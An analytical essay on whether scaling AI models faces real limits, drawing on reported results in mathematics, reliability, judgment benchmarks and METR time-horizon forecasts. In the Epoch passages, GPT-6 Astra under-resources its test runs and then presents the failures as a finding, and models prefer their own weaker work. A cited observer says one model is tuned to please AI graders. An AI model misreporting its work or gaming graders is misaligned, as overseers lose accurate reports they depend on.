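OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to years of research and large investments in pretraining and RL. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes the model as "lightly looped", which presumably means it passes text through some of its layers more than once. That would give it more computation per token without more parameters. So scale, training, a modest change to the architecture and a better test setup may all have contributed, and nobody has published an experiment that separates their effects. The results are strong evidence against a ceiling on this kind of reasoning, but they don't show that a larger model alone would have been enough.

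### Original mathematics

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor leaned toward the view that models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. Research mathematics is a severe test of that view, because the proof of an open problem isn't in any model's training data.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Days after the first proof, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a central open problem about which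 quantities are hard to calculate. Claude Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

Current methods can therefore produce results well beyond their training data, at least in mathematics. People still had some part in this. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he has said Claude far outpaced him near the end.

A proof checker probably matters as much as scale here. It lets a system try thousands of ideas and keep only the ones that work, both in training and while working on a new problem. Few other kinds of intellectual work have a comparable check.

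### Reliability and made-up facts

Marcus's main complaint, that language models would stay unreliable however large they became, has been harder to test. In 2022, he pointed to a test of implied meaning by Laura Ruis and her colleagues. The best model got 80.6% right, and size made hardly any difference for most models. Marcus thought it might be "game over" for scaling if scores on even one important task leveled off near 80%.

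In May 2026, after a new Claude model did very well on METR's software tasks, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires only a 50% success rate, which isn't what anyone means by reliable. He also credited much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and saw this as support for neurosymbolic AI. These tools surely help, but ChatGPT could already run code in 2023, so having them cannot by itself explain how much models have improved since.

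Models hallucinate, or confidently state something false, partly because tests reward guessing, as Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know", guessing earns 0.2 points on average, so training under this rule teaches the model to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.6 points on average. A bigger model trained under the first rule would answer more questions correctly but still guess at the rest, so the remedy is a different scoring rule.

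Another cause is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so it has to memorize it, and a model with finitely many parameters can't memorize everything. Larger models hold more of these facts, and a search engine supplies many of the others.

By late 2026 the problem had shrunk, though nobody has shown that it is gone. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, that the model's remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. This is one expert user's impression rather than a measured error rate.

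AI agents are still unreliable on long tasks, but they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks inside the company by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents still failed more than half the time in October, but both rates had at least doubled in seven months, which suggests they had not reached a ceiling.

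### Learning from few examples

Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people is partly about how much experience models need. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring this directly, because it counts the actions a player takes. According to Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes, GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It could therefore work out an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, or fewer.

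But Sutskever was also talking about the training that comes first. Before playing those games, Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps on similar games. People bring a childhood of play and whatever evolution gave them. Under Chollet's own definition of intelligence, which accounts for prior knowledge and experience, a model that learns a new game quickly after a huge amount of training may still be an inefficient learner overall. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that training can produce a fast learner, but not that the training itself has become more like human learning.

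For many practical purposes, only the speed of learning on the job matters. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed, so the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

Robotics is a more surprising case, given LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text don't understand the physical world. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat other leading models and most systems built specifically to control robots. It is still far from a child's competence in a messy kitchen, but LeCun's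 argument implied that general language models would remain poor at robotics, and they are now overtaking many systems built for the task.

### Lasting learning after training

Researchers have made less progress on continual learning than on any other claimed limit. Hassabis still listed it as unsolved in April 2026, and a larger model doesn't help as long as developers keep its parameters fixed during use.

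Leaving the parameters unfrozen causes another problem. When a developer trains a finished model further on one task, a process called fine-tuning, the model often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes that fine-tuning reassigns part of the model's limited capacity to the new task, and that this does more damage to tasks whose structure is less similar. If so, teaching a model a company's accounting rules might do little harm to its tax advice but more to its poetry. A larger model has more spare capacity, so scale could reduce the damage, but researchers still have to invent a safe way to update a model while it is in use.

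Developers work around this by storing information outside the parameters. An agent can write notes to a file and read them the next day. In the two ARC-AGI-3 setups, the same model scored 30 points higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests how much this can help.

But notes have limits. If a million tokens hold five days of learning, roughly in line with Amodei's estimate, a working year of 250 days would take 50 million tokens, far more than a model can usefully reread before each task. The model has to choose what to look up, and it can easily miss something whose importance nobody noticed at the time. Some skills, such as a feel for which colleague's estimates to trust, are hard to write down. Developers can instead retrain a model every few months on records of its use, but that is slow and mixes together the lessons from every customer.

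Scale has not produced lasting learning, and there is little reason to expect that it will. But this limit comes from how developers build and run models today. A new technique added to current models might remove it, as people like Hassabis expect, and letting models keep notes may already be good enough for many jobs.

### Judgment where success is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and nobody can quickly score a choice of research question. If training on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to such choices, models should be improving at them more slowly than at checkable tasks.

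METR looked for this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which came out on November 20. It included two tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results from a report in MIT Technology Review:

- Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful.
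- Models scored philosophical arguments for quality and did worse than people. METR probably used the same collection of expert-rated arguments that METR had included among five tasks when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

In the first test, METR also graded the designs against a bar. A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Models have improved at designing evaluations, but not yet enough for METR to use their designs. Both tests depend on human opinion, and METR's Matt Putz expects it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks.

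The most detailed evidence comes from Epoch AI, which has tried to automate its own work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his own job, and it failed all of them. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then expanded the test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

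*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in the October round, with an average of 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about what those models could do. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that readers would have struggled to understand it.

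The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), came out on November 17 and found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use models as the missing checkers.

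Average scores have improved more for some developers than for others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra a month earlier, while Fable 5.2 scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable, but a gain that large would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling on judgment. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability, so models that look equal on standard tests can differ greatly in how well they do an actual job.

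Mowshowitz noticed the same weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If he is right, intensive training on scores might make judgment worse, and more RL of the same kind would then widen the gap between the model's problem-solving and its judgment.

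A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks. Failures compound across the requirements of a job just as they do across steps. If a job has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time finishes about 1% of jobs. At 82% it finishes 14%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. If judgment improves this way, employers will see little change for a long time and then a lot at once. Epoch has already seen this with a basic chart-making task, which it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

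When a model writes poorly, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or its training fails to bring it out. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #196*, gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. They wrote better when she asked them to predict what came next than when she asked them to write it. This suggests that models learn more writing skill in pretraining than later training brings out. She also found that Google's new Gemini models were good at choosing which results of an experiment to highlight, a task on which Epoch's six models did poorly.

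### What impossibility proofs prove

Some researchers have tried to prove formally that scaling has limits, rather than measure them. In 2022, William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen argued that language models were poorly suited to learning the meaning of language without an infeasible amount of data. Even Marcus, who welcomed the result, thought it made too many assumptions to be conclusive.

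Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any list of models that a computer could write out, there is some set of correct answers on which every model makes at least one mistake. The proof builds those answers to order:

1. List all the models and all the possible questions.
2. See how the first model answers the first question, and declare a different answer correct.
3. Do the same with the second model and the second question, and so on down the list.

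Every model is now wrong about at least one question. No increase in size helps, because the larger model was already on the list.

The argument assumes that someone can choose the correct answers after seeing what the models will say. But the answers to real questions don't depend on what a model says. The sum of two numbers is fixed, for example, and a simple program can get every such sum right. So the theorem doesn't show that models must be wrong about medicine or history, or how often they will be wrong about anything. It also counts "I don't know" as a mistake if the chosen answer is something else, although admitting ignorance isn't a hallucination.

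Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model errs on infinitely many questions. Their proof has a small error, because its rule for matching models to questions picks each model only once. Returning to every model infinitely often could fix this, but the correct answers would still be chosen to make the models wrong.

Another argument for a limit uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. This limit is real because each program either stops or doesn't. But it doesn't apply to a model that may decline to answer, and the programs the model gets wrong might include very few that anyone cares about.

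Adding tools or a second model as a checker doesn't get around either theorem, because the combination is still a computer program. The theorems also apply to any person whose answers a computer could in principle reproduce. Even if human thought is not computable, no known person is right about everything or can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

Majumdar's main theorem, which is closer to everyday work, concerns tasks where the right output depends partly on information missing from the input, such as what the customer really wants. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the needed information that the input provides. No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or design.

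Suppose a manager might want any of 16 equally likely versions of a report. Picking one takes four bits of information, or the answers to four yes-or-no questions. If the manager's request only narrows the options to four, it supplies two of those bits, so a model can get at most 50% of the information it needs from the request. Even a perfect model would have a one-in-four chance of choosing the right version.

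The theorem assumes that the model can learn about the missing context only through its input, which must include any relevant facts the model memorized in training. It also fixes the input in advance, whereas a real system can ask questions, search a database or run a test. Majumdar covers this with a further theorem, which shows that extra context raises the ceiling until only matters of taste remain. In the example, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would raise it to 100%. The limit comes from the task rather than from current methods, since a new employee given the same vague request would face the same ceiling and ask the same questions.

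Majumdar finds some support for his theory in published test scores. When the leading models get similar scores on a mathematics test, those scores are near full marks, but on most writing tests their similar scores are well below that. He takes this as a sign that taste limits the writing scores. The leading models could instead all share a weakness in writing, which could be checked by seeing whether good human writers score higher on the same tests.

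He also proves that errors compound over a long output if each step carries some minimum risk of a fatal mistake. With a risk of 0.1% per step, a 5,000-step output has a 0.7% chance of success. The proof assumes that later text never repairs an earlier mistake, which is often untrue of reasoning models, since they can notice an error and start again before giving a final answer.

Checks help even more. Suppose a system splits those 5,000 steps into 50 parts and checks each part, with up to three attempts per part and a 90% chance that each attempt is right. With a perfect checker, the chance of finishing the job correctly rises from 0.7% to 96%. If the checker misses one wrong attempt in ten, the chance is 57%. Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion about which fields benefit, arguing that a program can check code piece by piece, but nobody can tell whether a line of a poem works until the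 rest of the poem is written.

Neither paper identifies anything that people can do but current methods can't. Their theorems apply to any system that answers questions, including people. The practical lesson of Majumdar's work is that progress depends heavily on good information and good checks.

### Should the remaining limits be trusted?

Believers in scaling conclude from this record that models keep passing their claimed limits, so nobody should trust the next one. They have a point. In 18 months, models went from 3% to 95.8% on puzzles that were supposed to show that they only memorize. People who inferred a ceiling from a low score have mostly been proved wrong, often within two years.

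But the sample is biased toward abilities that can be scored. ARC and the famous open problems of mathematics attract attention because everyone can agree on whether a model has solved them. For abilities that nobody can score, there is no record of whether models have overcome supposed limits. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI tests in general are biased toward clear-cut tasks, because their designers need results that a program can mark as success or failure.

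Skeptics argue instead that models come to pass tests because developers can check the answers and train for them, while the underlying gap in ability remains. Epoch AI found evidence consistent with this. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was a test in which models work without outside tools, a setup that recent RL had not focused on, although Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

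Checkability can't be the whole explanation, though. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for running models. Programming is the field where developers can most easily check results and train models, yet writing code had the lowest success rate of the three. Success may depend more on knowing a large, unusual codebase and what colleagues expect from it, which is closer to the problem of lasting learning.

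The skeptics' explanation also risks becoming impossible to refute. If every solved test is then said not to have measured real understanding, no result could count against it. It needs a prediction, and the natural one is that scores on hard-to-check work will stay flat while other scores rise. So far they haven't stayed flat. Evaluation design improved within a year, and Fable's average on Epoch's tasks appears to have risen by 17 points in about a month, though GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged score fits the prediction better.

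A claimed limit is more credible when its cause is something scaling doesn't change. A model's parameters stay frozen while it is in use, whatever its size, so it would be surprising if larger models alone began to retain what they learn from their work. The case for a limit on judgment is weaker, because the shortage of reliable scores slows training without stopping it, and developers can hire experts to grade a model's work. Judgment will probably keep improving more slowly than mathematical ability did, at a pace that depends on how cheaply developers can get grades they trust.

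## Does the record of progress show where it will end?

Nobody knows yet which remaining gaps scaling will close, so many forecasters look at the shape of past progress. They mostly use METR's chart of time horizons, which shows the length of tasks that models complete half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Models will be doing month-long projects within a couple of years if the chart shows exponential growth, but they may never do them if it shows the lower half of an S-shaped curve.

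### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a curve for each model in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

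ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The curves relating success to task length are quite flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Halving the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. Taken literally, the same curve gives a horizon of seven seconds at 99% success. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

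A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer.

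### From minutes to more than a day

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's early 2026 revision. The Opus 4.6 figure is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The Mythos Preview figure is from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!), and the latest is from Kinniment and colleagues.

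| Model | Date | Time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
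| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours | METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable |
| Leading public models | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Measured on newer, harder tasks |

The error ranges widened as models outgrew the test. In the early 2026 revision, METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

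The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The revision cut GPT-4's horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although neither model had changed. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

With the tasks held fixed, the growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, because such errors shift every model's horizon in the same direction. The analysis could not rule out that METR had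 recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the growth rate by making long tasks look shorter than they are.

### An S-shaped curve through the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a slowdown fits the same data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original horizons for the 15 models that had led the field. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

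An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. So the curve must have been at around 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

Models passed the ceiling almost immediately. The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes. Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, on the same set of tasks. That result could still have been noise, because its error range ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Noise is a much less likely explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's result. METR's revised tasks gave somewhat longer horizons for models of mid-2025, which would raise the ceiling to a little over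 four hours, but even the bottom of Opus 4.6's range was five hours.

The S-shaped curve had looked so good partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They added up squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. The typical error was about five minutes for the S-shaped curve and 18 for METR's exponential. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of ten minutes when METR measured five is penalized no more than one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3%, even though the first is wrong by a factor of two. The result therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons METR knows least precisely. Its range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 81 to 411 minutes, so matching the central estimate to within five minutes is very little evidence that a curve is right.

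Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was not fair. They said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

Their second model has aged better. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability comes mostly from pretraining, and reasoning ability comes from training models to think at length. In the fitted model, each follows its own S-shaped curve over time, with the inflection point at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from reasoning arrived just as gains from pretraining were flattening out, so the two curves together looked like a single exponential.

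Ge and colleagues also proved a general version of this. If several technologies multiply one another's effects, and their inflection points are evenly spaced, the product keeps rising steeply until the last inflection and then flattens. For example, if three techniques arrive two years apart, and each multiplies ability tenfold over two years and then stops helping, a chart of ability shows steady growth for six years but doesn't show whether anyone is about to find a fourth technique.

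The pretraining half of that account fits the long flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss that Mowshowitz pointed out, but not the steep fall that followed. The two-part model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have given about five hours by that month, and models had already passed that in the winter. But the model predicts a plateau only if there is no other breakthrough. Someone could count the recovery in pretraining as that breakthrough, which makes the claim hard to refute.

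### Why early data cannot decide

METR had rejected S-shaped curves for a different reason. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so when the data cover only that part, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

A made-up case shows how long the two can stay together. Suppose time horizons are doubling every four months but will level off at 100 hours. If E is what a pure exponential would give and L is the ceiling, the S-shaped curve that starts on the same path gives:

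S = E / (1 + E/L)

| Months after the exponential reads 10 hours | Exponential | S-shaped curve | Difference | Doubling time on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 0 | 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9% | 4.4 months |
| 6 | 28 hours | 22 hours | 22% | 5.1 months |
| 13 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% | 8 months |
| 20 | 320 hours | 76 hours | 76% | 17 months |

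When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the two curves differ by 9%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could have been too high by a factor of two or too low by a factor of five, so no single measurement could reveal a gap that small. The curves differ by a factor of two only when the exponential reaches 100 hours, about 13 months later, and even then one measurement as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6 couldn't show which curve is right.

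The doubling time would reveal a ceiling earlier, but so far only one close to what models can already do. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the doubling time would have lengthened to about 5.5 months by the time models reached 27 hours. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months counts against a ceiling that low, unless growth slowed too recently for the estimate to show it. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about 40 times what models can already do, the doubling time at 27 hours would be 4.1 months instead of 4, too small a difference to detect.

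### Whether the scale is even

All of this assumes that each doubling of the horizon is about the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. The two statisticians let the data determine the relationship instead:

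ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The number α stands for a model's ability, and f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The shape of f is the same for every model. They found that f is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a three-minute one. Increasing the length of task a model can do from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves with this flat stretch also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curves did.

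Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding changes what that growth implies about ability. The increase from GPT-4's few minutes to half an hour took less improvement in ability than it seemed to, and the increase since then has taken more. Measured by ability, progress has sped up more than the chart shows, which is the opposite of the S-shaped story. The same effect could mislead people in future. If 200-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 50-hour ones, horizons will jump with little change in the models. If difficulty instead rises sharply somewhere above 30 hours, the chart will flatten even if models keep improving at the same pace.

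*How to game the METR plot* makes a related complaint. Anyone who knows the share of tasks a model got right and the lengths of all the tasks can roughly reproduce the model's horizon without knowing which tasks it solved, so the horizon is mostly a test score expressed in hours. A developer whose training data happened to resemble a group of METR's tasks could raise its model's horizon even if those tasks were all short.

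*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* extends the objection to every measure of AI ability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so a chart can't establish that progress is exponential or that it is stalling. This seems right about ability in the abstract. METR's series curves sharply upward when plotted in hours and is roughly a straight line when plotted in doublings. For an employer who pays by the hour, though, hours aren't an arbitrary scale. That employer needs to know whether METR's hours correspond to hours of real work.

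### Slower growth inside AI companies

Naam thinks benchmark forecasts overstate how well AI agents perform at real work. In November 2026, he compared these forecasts with the first detailed figures on how agents perform inside AI companies. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from METR's chart and Epoch AI's ability index were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

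METR had expected part of this gap, but a factor of ten at most, because an expert who knows a project can work much faster than a contractor new to it. METR had also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

If both measures grew at the same pace, the 33-fold gap would mean only a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. So Naam's claim about growth is more important. He found that the length of task that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

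OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours, which OpenAI published for March and October, allow a rough check. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each pair gives:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but they suggest that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. Agents at OpenAI improved only somewhat more slowly than METR's trend at a 50% success rate, but barely improved at 80%. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in roughly half a year. Models have become much more reliable on clean tasks, and Naam has good evidence that this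 has hardly carried over to office work.

Part of the reason may be that agents fail at some office tasks whatever their length. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody knows exactly how large it is. Researchers also change which tasks they give agents. OpenAI warned that this might explain part of the improvement, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The change could also hide improvement, if people give agents harder work as they come to trust them.

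OpenAI itself is more hopeful. In September, it announced that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with Naam's 16-minute figure, because a system that sometimes finishes a three-day task may still fail one short task in five. Naam's critics can cite the long tasks such a system finishes, but his supporters can reply that it is still unreliable on short ones. Hanania took the supporters' side in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, using Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend as a reason to expect powerful AI soon.

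METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that doesn't require choosing a success rate. METR gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot with only one task, and that task had a clear measure of success. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether real work is speeding up as quickly as the horizons suggest.

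### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." GPT-3.5, from the same month, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Lee. The latest figure is 27 hours, about 3,000 times longer, so the title was badly wrong if read as a forecast of where progress would stop. Marcus also argued that models would remain unreliable, and Naam's figures give that part of his argument some support.

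Marcus now warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy." A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to continue at that rate and weigh a trillion pounds at the age of 12. In 2026, Marcus applied this both to AI's abilities and to a forecast that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in 2030. The comparison fits revenue better, because revenue can't outgrow the economy. People know when a baby will stop growing because they have seen adults, but they have no such precedent for AI's abilities. The example therefore shows that exponential growth ends, but doesn't help predict when it will end for AI.

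Some forecasts can't be graded yet. In December 2023, Dwarkesh Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the skeptics were right about language models. Three years of rapid progress fit the first view better but don't refute the second, because a skeptic could expect the same progress followed by a stall in 2030.

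GPT-5's release in August 2025 led many people to expect a slowdown. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the 80% figure strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. The reader couldn't see how any model would manage that in 2025, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in the first half of 2026, only months later than *AI 2027* had projected, so the comment was misleading about the trend.

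The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. By late 2025, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, was saying that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that 2030 or so looked more likely. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration that occurred at about 4%.

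A single report thus shifted a median by three years. That may be a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it also shows how weakly the earlier evidence had constrained the date. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The article also quotes Paul Christiano's warning of a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The six-month limit makes the warning easy to check, but because it gives no numerical probability, six months without such a disaster would hardly count against it.

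Other forecasters have been surprised too. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR put Anthropic's overall speedup at about two, with AI responsible for most of it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in early 2026, a METR researcher decided it was no longer plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours. By late November, METR had measured a horizon of 27 hours, much closer to the 24 hours the researcher had abandoned. The newer tasks are harder, so the horizon on the older kind of task might well be longer. Even so, forecasters who correct for having been too cautious can easily overshoot.

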